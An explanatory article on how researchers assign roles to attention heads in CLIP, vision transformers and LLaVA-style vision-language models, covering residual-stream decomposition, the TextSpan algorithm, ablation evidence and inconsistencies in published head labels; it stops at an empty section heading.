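# Roles of attention heads in CLIP, vision transformers and vision-language models

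## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to give it a role?

A transformer is a neural network that holds its input as a sequence of vectors and rewrites them layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for language models and a common one for image models. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are small units that run in parallel and copy information from some positions in the sequence to others. An image transformer can have several hundred heads, and a system that adds a language model to answer questions about pictures can have more than a thousand.

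Since 2023, researchers have tried to identify what individual heads in these models do, such as tracking color or picking out the object a phrase names. Describing a head this way gives it a role. How much that role implies depends on the arithmetic inside the head and the head's position in the model.

### From pixels to a residual stream

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to produce a vector of fixed length, the patch's token. The network then treats these tokens much as a language model treats words. In the ViT-L/14 version, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 16 rows of 16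 patches, and the 588 numbers in each patch (14 × 14 pixels in three color channels) become a vector of 1,024 numbers.

The network also adds a learned vector to each token to indicate its position in the image. At the start of training, these position vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbors. An extra token, called the class token, goes at the front of the sequence and doesn't correspond to any patch. Its vector after the last layer represents the whole image.

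Each layer then has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vectors it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

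Only attention heads move information between positions, so information about the image can reach the class token only through them. The final class-token vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything that the attention blocks and MLPs added to it. Layer normalization, a rescaling step, complicates this sum a little, but Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) show in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* how to absorb it into the separate terms.

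### Where a head looks and what it writes

Take one head, and let $x_j$ be the residual-stream vector at position $j$. The head has four learned matrices. With three of them it turns each vector into a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, all much shorter than $x_j$ itself. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position and converts the results into weights:

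$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls. The weights are positive and sum to one. If the scaled products of one query with three keys are 2, 0 and 0, the first position gets about 79% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally.

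The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and maps it back to full length with its fourth matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The first formula gives the weights $a_{ij}$, which describe where the head "looks". The weights for one position $i$, drawn over the image as a heat map, form the head's attention map. The second formula gives the head output, which is what the head "writes" into the residual stream at position $i$. "Looks" and "writes" are only shorthand for these two calculations.

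Elhage and colleagues call the choice of source positions "completely separable" from the information that the head moves. The attention weights depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, whereas $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head extracts from a position and how it writes that information to its output. Two heads could have identical attention maps, both focused on a dog, but one could write the dog's breed and the other the color of its coat. A third head could have the same map and write almost nothing, if its value matrix sends the dog's patches close to zero.

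We can speak of a single head's output because the outputs of all the heads in a block are added together. Vaswani and colleagues described an attention block as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and summing the results. Each head also reads and writes through far fewer dimensions than the model's full width. ViT-L/14 divides its width of 1,024 among 16 heads, which leaves 64 dimensions per head.

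In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues inspected attention maps and wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". Giving a head a role means claiming that one short description covers what the head does across many inputs. The description can be about what the head outputs or where it attends, and neither implies the other. For example, researchers label a head "color" because its output varies with the colors in the image. They call a head in a vision-language model a localization head because its attention map consistently falls on the object that the text refers to.

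### CLIP, where images and captions share a space

Much of the work on head roles in vision concerns CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two encoders. One turns an image into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector of the same length, and the match between the two is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

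$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch of N pairs, it raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

The shared space lets CLIP classify images without further training, which is called "zero-shot" classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "An image of a {class}", CLIP encodes the sentences and the image, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence lies closest to the image. In 2021 the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its labeled training images.

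In the last step of the image encoder, a single learned matrix maps the final class-token vector into the space that images and texts share. That vector is a sum that includes each head's contribution, and the matrix can be applied to each term separately, so every head's contribution can be placed in the same space as the captions. One can then measure how well the output of a single head matches a text such as "An isosceles triangle". Gandelsman and colleagues built their method on this property. They analyzed OpenCLIP models, which have the same design as CLIP but were trained on a different dataset, the public LAION-2B.

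### Heads in two places

Unlike CLIP, which can rank texts but not produce them, a vision-language model can generate text. It typically consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, as Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*. The LLaVA family is a simple case. In the original version, presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector is a single learned matrix that converts CLIP's patch vectors into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced that matrix with a two-layer MLP and moved to a CLIP encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels. Their model, LLaVA-1.5, is old by now, but researchers still commonly study it and were doing so as recently as August 2026.

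According to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. The image is 336 pixels on each side and each patch is 14 pixels on each side, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The patches account for all the tokens, so LLaVA-1.5 leaves out the class token, whose vector CLIP compares with captions. A head's role in CLIP therefore does not necessarily carry over to LLaVA-1.5 if that role depends on what the head adds to the class token.

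The language model receives the image tokens followed by the question tokens as one sequence, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Question tokens can therefore attend to image tokens, but not the reverse. In a vision encoder, every patch can attend to every other, as Joseph explains in the 2024 guide *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. The vision encoder does not receive the question, so it computes the same patch vectors whatever the user asks. A head whose attention map changes with the wording of the question must therefore be in the language model.

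| Component | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, image encoder | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, text encoder | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, language model | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |

The CLIP figures come from Radford and colleagues, who list the same numbers for the 336-pixel encoder. The language model figures come from *ViCA* (2026). LLaVA-1.5-7B does not use CLIP's text encoder, so it has 384 heads in the image encoder and 1,024 in the language model, or 1,408 in total. *Visual Instruction Tuning* considers patch vectors from both before and after the image encoder's last layer. If a model takes them from before that layer, the layer's 16 heads go unused.

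Papers refer to heads by layer and number, as in L22H1 for layer 22, head 1, but their numbering differs. Gandelsman and colleagues count from zero, so L23 is the last of the 24 layers in ViT-L/14. Kang and colleagues count from one, describing L14 H24 as the 24th head in the 14th layer.

### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Attention maps are the easiest evidence to get, since the model computes them anyway. They show which patches or words a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them or whether the rest of the model uses that information.

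Attention maps have to be read head by head. When Kang and colleagues averaged the maps of all heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the result was sparse and noisy, although some single heads consistently highlighted the object in question. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar contrast in the same model in *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*. At one layer they kept only 16 of the 576 image tokens, chosen by their average attention over either all 32 heads of the layer or just 6 heads whose attention was sharply concentrated for the key words of the question. On POPE, a benchmark for whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, using the 6 heads gave an F1 score 13.7 points higher when tokens were discarded at the 7th layer. The difference faded in deeper layers. So the maps of some heads hold usable information about where the relevant patches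 are, at least early in the language model.

The amount of attention is a poorer guide. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the heads of the first layer put the most weight on image tokens, but layers 14 and 22 mattered most for counting objects. The paper measured this by activation patching, which means overwriting a head's output with its output on a different input and checking whether the answer changes. In a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the important heads in the middle layers were also the ones most focused on the image. Whether attention tracks importance seems to depend on the model, so one has to check each time.

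Text descriptions of a head's output show what the head adds to the image representation. TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, greedily searches a large pool of sentences for those that best match how a CLIP head's output varies from image to image. For L22H1 in ViT-L/14 it returned "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and the researchers labeled the head "shapes". The descriptions cannot name a property that no sentence in the pool mentions, and the method in this form needs a model whose output space also contains text. Gandelsman and colleagues also report that not every head captures a single property, so a head's descriptions may have no common theme.

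A trained probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher fits to predict some property from a vector inside the model. Joseph proposes using probes to measure how much "cat" and how much "dog" a given patch's token contains at each layer. Probes work in any model and for any property with labeled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to extract from the vector, but not that the model uses it, or even that the model produced it.

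Radford and colleagues' results on handwritten digits illustrate the problem, although they concern CLIP's whole representation and not a single head. A linear classifier fitted to that representation recognized 99.2% of the digits, while CLIP's zero-shot procedure recognized 88.4%, so the representation evidently held more information about digits than the zero-shot procedure extracted. But a linear classifier on the raw pixels reached 92.5%, so a high probe score means little without the same probe's score on the input for comparison.

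Researchers test whether a head matters by removing its contribution and measuring how much worse the model does at a task. In this field they usually use mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many images. This is gentler than replacing the output with zero, because it keeps the part that is the same for every image and removes only what the component contributed about this particular image. A drop in performance shows that the task depended on the head, but not what the head contributed. Removing a head that carries relevant information may also cause no drop, because a second head may supply the same information. Gandelsman and colleagues raise the related possibility that some heads have a coherent role only in combination, which tests of one head at a time could miss.

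Activation patching is closely related to removal. In an ordinary vision transformer, Joseph found that overwriting the output of layer 11, head 4 at the class token changed the model's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. She tested this on a single demonstration image and lists as an open problem whether the head does the same on other pictures containing both animals. Until someone checks, it would be premature to describe its role as that of a "cat-dog head".

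### Direct contributions and indirect effects

A head's output can contribute directly to the result as one of the terms summed to make the final vector. It can also have indirect effects, because every later layer receives it through the residual stream, where it can change what later heads attend to and what they output.

Text descriptions of CLIP heads cover only their direct contributions, and the ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues have the same limit. They ran the model normally and then replaced selected terms in the final sum with their averages, so later layers still received the original outputs. In ViT-L/14, replacing the terms from all the MLPs at once lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the terms from all attention layers except the last four also changed accuracy little, but when they included those four, accuracy collapsed. They concluded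 that the direct contributions that matter come almost entirely from the last four attention layers, and they labeled the 64 heads in those layers of ViT-L/14.

The other 320 heads may still be needed. The late heads use patch vectors built by twenty earlier layers, and replacing a term in the final sum leaves those vectors unchanged. Interventions inside a running model can give the opposite ranking. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) reports that intervening on the language model's attention in layers 1–7 reduced accuracy by 13%, while doing so in layers 22–31 reduced it by only 0.5%. These figures come from a different kind of model and a different task, so they do not contradict those for CLIP, but they do show that a ranking by direct contribution can be a poor guide to a ranking by total effect.

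How much of a head's effect the direct contribution captures depends on the head's position in the model. Only one MLP follows the last attention layer of CLIP's image encoder, so for heads in that layer the direct contribution is nearly the whole effect. For a head in the middle of the encoder, it may be a small part. In LLaVA-1.5, the vision encoder's heads make no direct contribution to the answer. Their output has to pass through the projector, and then heads in the language model have to move it from the image tokens to the position where the answer begins.

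## How can text show what a CLIP head contributes?

A head in CLIP ViT-L/14 adds 1,024 numbers to the class token's vector, but the numbers alone don't show whether they represent color or shape. To match these numbers with sentences, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023; presented at ICLR 2024) split CLIP's image vector into a sum with a separate term for each head. Their TextSpan algorithm then describes in text how each head's term varies from image to image.

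### From one image vector to a term for each head

Let $Z^l$ hold the vectors at all positions after layer $l$, and let $Z^0$ hold the vectors that enter the first layer. Each layer makes two additions:

$$\hat{Z}^l = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^l = \hat{Z}^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)$$

MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, which is the attention block. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Z^1 = Z^0 + \mathrm{MSA}^1(Z^0) + \mathrm{MLP}^1(\hat{Z}^1)$ for the first layer, and the same substitution works for every layer up to the last, $L$. Let $P$ be the learned matrix that takes the class token's final vector into the shared space, which in ViT-L/14 means turning 1,024 numbers into 768. Applied to each term separately, it gives the image vector as

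$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{\text{cls}}$$

For a 24-layer model, the sum has 49 terms: the starting vector, 24 attention terms and 24 MLP terms. Leaving layer normalization aside for now, the sum is exact. Attention blocks and MLPs are nonlinear functions of their inputs, but the equation only adds their outputs after the model has computed them. Indirect effects therefore have no term of their own. If layer 5 changes what layer 20 does, the change is part of layer 20's term.

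The attention terms split further, first by head and then by position. Merging a head's value and output matrices into one matrix $W_{VO}$ gives

$$[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to position $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at that position. Position 0 is the class token itself. Applying $P$ to a single summand gives the smallest unit of the decomposition:

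$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

For a 224 × 224 pixel image, ViT-L/14 has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 of these units, each a vector of 768 numbers in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. Summing one head's units over all positions gives $c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}$, the head's direct contribution to the image vector.

The dot product $\langle M_{\text{text}}(t), c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}\rangle$ measures how well that contribution matches a text $t$. The scores of all heads, all MLPs and the starting vector add up to the text's dot product with the whole image vector. CLIP divides that total by the length of the image vector, which is the same for every caption, so the division doesn't change how captions rank. If both text vectors have length one and a head's contribution scores 0.5 higher with "a beach" than with "a desert", the head shifts the comparison toward "a beach"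 by 0.5 before the division.

Summing the same units over layers and heads, but not over positions, gives each patch a score for a given text, and these scores form a heat map. Gandelsman and colleagues thresholded such maps to separate the object from the background in 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their union, averaged 54.5%, against 47.5% for the best earlier method in their comparison and 43.8% for raw attention maps. The same method can map a single head's contributions. For the text "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches that contributed through head L22H13 were those showing the Eiffel Tower. A patch's vector in a late layer already contains information from other patches, so the map shows where the head took information from, which may not be where that information first entered the model.

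### Handling layer normalization

Between the last layer and the matrix $P$, CLIP normalizes the class token's vector $x$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. This seems to break the sum apart, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on all the terms together. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image first and record the two values. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ known, the normalization is just a rescaling and a shift:

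$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \odot x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right)$$

The rescaling is absorbed into $P$ and the shift is divided equally among all the units $c_{i,l,h}$, so the terms still add up to the vector that CLIP produces.

Dividing the shift equally is a convention, and a fairly harmless one, since each head in ViT-L/14 receives only 1/384 of it. The rescaling matters more because its size depends on $\sigma$, to which every component of the model contributes. The same head output can therefore count for more in one image than in another because the other components' outputs differ.

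The model also normalizes the input to every attention block and every MLP. This changes the vectors that a head receives but doesn't affect the sum, because the head's output is still added directly to the residual stream.

### Why the search covers only the last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan only to the 64 heads in the last four layers, because the other direct contributions hardly affected accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives their mean-ablation results for three OpenCLIP models. They replaced the MLP terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, and did the same for the units at position 0, through which the class token takes information from its own earlier vector instead of from the patches.

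| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 70.22 | 75.25 | 77.95 |
| MLP terms averaged | 67.04 | 74.12 | 76.30 |
| Class-token units averaged | 69.37 | 74.38 | 76.89 |
| Both averaged | 67.32 | 73.87 | 76.29 |

In ViT-B/16, averaging both sets of terms reduced performance slightly less than averaging the MLP terms alone. The losses evidently aren't additive, and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

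The case for ignoring the early heads rests on ImageNet classes. A direct contribution that helped CLIP with another task, such as reading a street sign, could be removed without changing the ImageNet score. The case also leaves out indirect effects, which pass through later layers. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studies such effects, but for individual MLP neurons rather than heads.

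### TextSpan, line by line

For one head, let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be its contributions to $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their average. For a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$, let $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ be the projection onto the space that their vectors span. Gandelsman and colleagues define the variance that the texts explain as

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \right\rVert^2$$

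and they want the set of $m$ texts for which this is largest. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, solves the problem when any direction is allowed. When each direction has to come from a sentence in a pool, no formula gives the answer, and trying every set is hopeless: there are more than $10^{130}$ ways to choose 60 sentences from 3,498. TextSpan therefore chooses one sentence at a time.

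1. It stacks the head's contributions as the rows of a matrix $C$ and the text vectors of the $M$ candidate sentences as the rows of a matrix $R$. The rows of $R$ enter after a projection onto the space that the head's outputs span, which discards the part of a text vector that the head cannot produce.
2. It computes $D = RC^T$. Row $j$ of $D$ lists the dot products of sentence $j$ with the head's contributions, one for each image.
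3. It finds the row with the highest variance, $j^*$, and adds that sentence to the list.
4. From each image's row $C[k]$ it subtracts the part that lies along the chosen direction, $\frac{\langle C[k], R[j^*]\rangle}{\lVert R[j^*]\rVert^2} R[j^*]$. It adds the same part to a second matrix, $C'$, which starts at zero and grows into a reconstruction of the head's output.
5. It subtracts the part along the chosen direction from every text vector as well. The chosen sentence becomes zero and cannot win again.
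6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the list has $m$ sentences.

For example, suppose a head contributes (3, 1) to an image of a red ball, (−3, −1) to one of a blue box, (3, −1) to one of a red box and (−3, 1) to one of a blue ball. The pool has three texts, each with a vector of length one.

| Text | Vector | Dot products with the four images | Variance | Vector after "red" is gone | New variance |
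|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| round | (0, 1) | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| crimson | (0.8, 0.6) | 3, −3, 1.8, −1.8 | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |

"Red" has the highest variance, so it comes first. Subtracting its direction leaves the outputs (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1) and (0, 1). "Crimson" started with much higher variance than "round", but most of that came from the part it shares with "red". Its variance is now only 0.36, so "round" comes second.

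The dot products for "red" are negative as often as positive, so a description on TextSpan's list names an axis along which the head's output varies, not necessarily something the head detects. The two blue objects are at the other end of the "red" axis, but they don't appear on the list.

Because TextSpan uses variance, it also ignores anything a head adds equally to every image. If the head in the example added (0, 5) to each of its four outputs, the variances in the table would stay the same. Similarly, if a head pushed every image equally toward "a photograph", TextSpan's description of the head would not include that effect.

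### What follows from leaving the text vectors unscaled

After step 5, the text vectors no longer have length one, and the algorithm as Gandelsman and colleagues printed it does not restore their length. In the example, "round" is picked second over "crimson" only because the remainder of "crimson", (0, 0.6), is short. Either word together with "red" spans the whole plane and explains all of the head's variance, which is 10, so the two words tie on the measure that TextSpan is meant to maximize. They would also tie in the algorithm if it rescaled the remainder of "crimson" to length one.

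A sentence's score is the variance it would newly explain multiplied by the square of its remaining length. A sentence that would explain 3 more units of variance but has half its length left scores 0.75, which is less than the score of a full-length sentence that would explain only 1. So even a single round of TextSpan doesn't always pick the sentence that would explain the most, and near-synonyms of earlier picks are at a disadvantage in later rounds. The projection in step 1 has a similar effect before the first round, since it shortens sentences that lie mostly outside the head's space.

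The bias toward new content mostly helps readers of the list. After "red" is removed, what remains of "crimson" points exactly along "round". With rescaling, the list could have read "red, crimson" even though the second direction separates balls from boxes. Leaving the vectors short makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out. TextSpan prints each sentence whole, but the direction it uses is only what remains of the sentence's vector after all earlier picks are removed, so the first description on a list can be read nearly literally and the fortieth much less so.

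Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, connected TextSpan with an older family of signal-processing algorithms. They showed that the scores are the same whether one uses the shortened text vectors or the original ones. In the second round, the head's outputs contain nothing along "red", so the full vector of "crimson", (0.8, 0.6), has dot products of 0.6 and −0.6 with them and again a variance of 0.36. TextSpan is therefore the same as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, except for the projection in step 1 and the use of variance. That method was published in 2006 for approximating many signals with a few shared building blocks. It ranks candidates by the sum of the absolute dot products, so it would count what a head adds to every image. With the extra (0, 5) from above, it would pick "round" first.

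### Rebuilding CLIP from sentences

To test whether the descriptions capture what matters in the heads' output, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contribution of each of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 with its projection onto the space spanned by that head's own TextSpan sentences. They set all the other terms, from the MLPs and the earlier attention layers, to their averages, and then classified ImageNet images. With 60 sentences per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the unchanged model. Some of the 2.48-point drop comes from the averaging, since averaging the MLP terms alone had lowered accuracy by 1.13 points.

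Each head in ViT-L/14 has only 64 dimensions, so the reduction from 768 dimensions to 60 that Gandelsman and colleagues describe is less impressive than it looks. The matrices that carry a head's output into the shared space can't add dimensions, although constant terms and the layer-normalization shift may add a few. Any 60 independent directions in a space of about 64 would leave little out, whatever sentences they came from.

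Comparisons between pools at the same list length are better evidence. Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan with lists of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 entries and with three pools of 3,498 entries each: their image descriptions, the most common English words, and random vectors that correspond to no text. The image descriptions gave the highest accuracy at every length. So sentences about images fit the directions along which the late heads vary better than single words or random vectors do, and pool size can't explain the difference.

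None of this tests whether a description correctly names what a head does. The projection depends only on the space the sentences span, and different sentences can span the same space. In the example with the red ball, "red, crimson" would reconstruct the head's output as perfectly as "red, round". To check the meaning of the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the images for which a head's contribution best matched its top sentences. They report that the images fit the text, but they judged this by eye, without a score.

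The printed lists are also much shorter than the lists behind the accuracy figure. Gandelsman and colleagues print the first five of the 60 sentences for each head. Basile and colleagues examined vision transformers of the same size, including two versions of CLIP, and found that the first principal component of a head in the late layers explained only around 10% of its variance. No other direction can explain more, so five sentences would cover at most about half of a typical late head's variance, and probably much less.

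Basile and colleagues also compared TextSpan's five sentences for each late head with five sentences chosen to match only the head's first principal component. The two lists were very similar for L22H8, whose TextSpan sentences all name letters of the alphabet. They differed substantially for other heads, which suggests that what those heads do is spread over several components. Basile and colleagues also estimated how many variables a head's outputs depend on, allowing for curved relationships. This number fell toward the end of the network, while the number of straight-line directions needed to describe the outputs kept rising. TextSpan uses only straight-line directions, so it may need many sentences to describe a head whose outputs vary in only a few ways.

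### What the candidate pool leaves out

TextSpan can only choose from the sentences it is given. Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to generate them, asking for short, general descriptions that covered "almost all the possible images". They gave examples, including "An image with cold green tones", "Warm indoor scene" and "A photo that presents anger", and asked for one characteristic at a time. After looking at the first batch, they asked for more sentences of some kinds they had seen in it, such as those about colors and letters, which brought the total to 3,498.

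These additions affect how specialized a head appears. The top five sentences for L22H8 are all of the form "A photo with the letter V", which is possible only because the pool has at least five letter sentences. If the pool had contained just one, the same head with the same outputs would have produced one letter sentence followed by four about other things, and a reader might have called the head mixed. If the researchers added sentences of a certain kind, that kind is more likely to fill a head's list than kinds they didn't think of. A head that responds to camera height or image compression would look equally specialized only if the pool had several sentences about those properties.

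TextSpan also always returns the $m$ best sentences from its pool, even if none of them fits well. For L20H3, the top five include "Image snapped in Spain", "An image of a Preschool Teacher" and "A breeze". This head may have no single role, or it may have one that no sentence in the pool describes, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone. Reporting the share of variance that the sentences explain would help somewhat, because a low share from the first few would suggest a poor fit.

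Gandelsman and colleagues also tested a larger pool of sentences. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they asked ChatGPT for 40 characteristics shared by nearly all images of the class, without naming the class. This produced 28,767 different sentences, about eight times as many as the general pool. Short lists from the larger pool gave higher accuracy than equally short lists from the general one, but with 60 sentences per head the two pools performed about the same. One would expect this convergence if 60 directions cover nearly all of a head's space. The larger pool's advantage with short lists could have come from its size, from being built around the same classes used to measure accuracy, or both.

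TextSpan's results also depend on the choice of images. It describes how a head's output varies over a given set of images, so the method can't reveal that a head is sensitive to handwriting, for example, if no image contains any. This may matter less for specialized heads, because Basile and colleagues found that their principal components stayed much the same across datasets. Analyzing a head's weights alone would remove the dependence on images, but the result would still have to be described in words.

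Later work has tried to avoid writing the pool of descriptions by hand. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit to models that generate text, and takes its candidates from the model's unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses it to turn its final vector into a score for each possible next token. On trivia questions, the method described one head in the language model Mistral-7B by the tokens "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". But each token is a word or a piece of one, so the pool can't contain a description like "Photo taken from above", and in CLIP single words had done worse than sentences.

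*Head Pursuit* can also start from a chosen concept and find the heads related to it. For color, for example, it keeps only the rows for color words and measures how much of each head's variance those rows explain. It then ranks all heads by that amount, so heads unrelated to color rank low. The user must still supply the concept and the word list, so the method will miss any role that nobody thinks to test for.

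*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan links a head to descriptions but doesn't assign it an explicit concept label either. A label such as "shapes" or "colors" comes from a person or a language model that reads the descriptions and identifies what they have in common.

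## Which roles do CLIP's late heads have, and how firm are the labels?

Gandelsman and colleagues printed TextSpan's first five descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 (layers 20 to 23). In roughly a third of these lists, all five descriptions share an obvious theme. Other lists have a theme with one or two exceptions, and many have no theme. Very few of the clear cases are in layer 20. The paper's main table labels nine selected heads. The appendix has only the lists, so readers have to supply the labels for most heads themselves.

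### Clear cases and shared roles

| Head | Published label | Some of its five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22H1 | Shapes | "An isosceles triangle", "Rectangular object", "A sphere" |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", and the same for F, D, T and X |
| L23H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" |
| L21H11 | Geo-locations | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
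| L22H11 | Colors | "A charcoal gray color", "Minimalist white backdrop", "Image with a red color" |

Even for these heads, the label involves a choice. The list for L23H10 mixes numbers of things with written numbers, although three dogs look nothing like the digit 3. "Counting" fits only the first kind, and "numbers" would cover both. For L22H11, four of the five descriptions are about gray, sepia, white or black and white, and only one names a hue, so "how colorful the image is" would fit at least as well as "colors".

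Several themes appear in more than one head. The next table groups heads by theme and includes a head only if at least four of its five descriptions fit. It leaves out some borderline cases, and another reader might group a few heads differently.

| Theme | Heads |
|---|---|
| Color | L21H0, L21H9, L22H10, L22H11, L23H8 |
| Geographic location | L21H1, L21H11, L22H13, L23H6 |
| Type of place (park, airport, home) | L20H6, L22H2, L23H3 |
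| People | L21H2, L23H4 |
| Animals | L22H6, L23H2 |
| Textures and patterns | L22H0, L23H12 |
| Number | L20H4, L23H10 |

Heads with the same theme aren't necessarily duplicates. L22H10's list has yellow, orange, green and pink, while L22H11's has mostly grays, so the two may cover different colors. Among the location heads, L21H1 and L22H13 share three of their five descriptions: the Netherlands, the southeastern United States and the Australian bushlands. This overlap is very unlikely to be chance, given 3,498 sentences to choose from, and suggests that the two heads write along similar directions. Five descriptions are too few to tell whether either head could replace the other.

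### Head numbers that disagree

The head numbers don't always match between the main table and the appendix, so they are worth checking before reusing the labels. In the main table, L23H12 is labelled "Textures" and has descriptions of pointillism (painting with small dots), basket weave, barcodes, houndstooth and quilted fabric. The appendix lists the same five descriptions, in the same order, under L22H0. Its layer-23 table gives L23H12 a different list, with polka dots, stripes, checks, pointillism and, oddly, "Photo taken in Galápagos Islands".

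A figure in the appendix also pairs L23H12 with polka dots, stripes and checks. The main table therefore most likely has L22H0's list under the wrong head number. The label still fits after the correction, because both heads' lists are mainly about repeated patterns, but L23H12 is less purely a pattern head than the main table suggests.

Other published labels and head numbers also conflict. L22H3 is an "object head" in one of Gandelsman and colleagues' figures and a "location head" in another. Its list in the appendix consists of legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table, which fits "object" and might fit "clothing" even better. In a third figure, the color list of L21H0 appears under the number L21H10. *Pruning the Paradox* lists a "People" head as L23H11, but the head's five descriptions match those of L23H4 in the earlier appendix line for line. A researcher who removes a head by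 its published number could therefore remove the wrong one, though these mismatches don't cast doubt on whether heads for texture or people exist.

### Heads without a clear role

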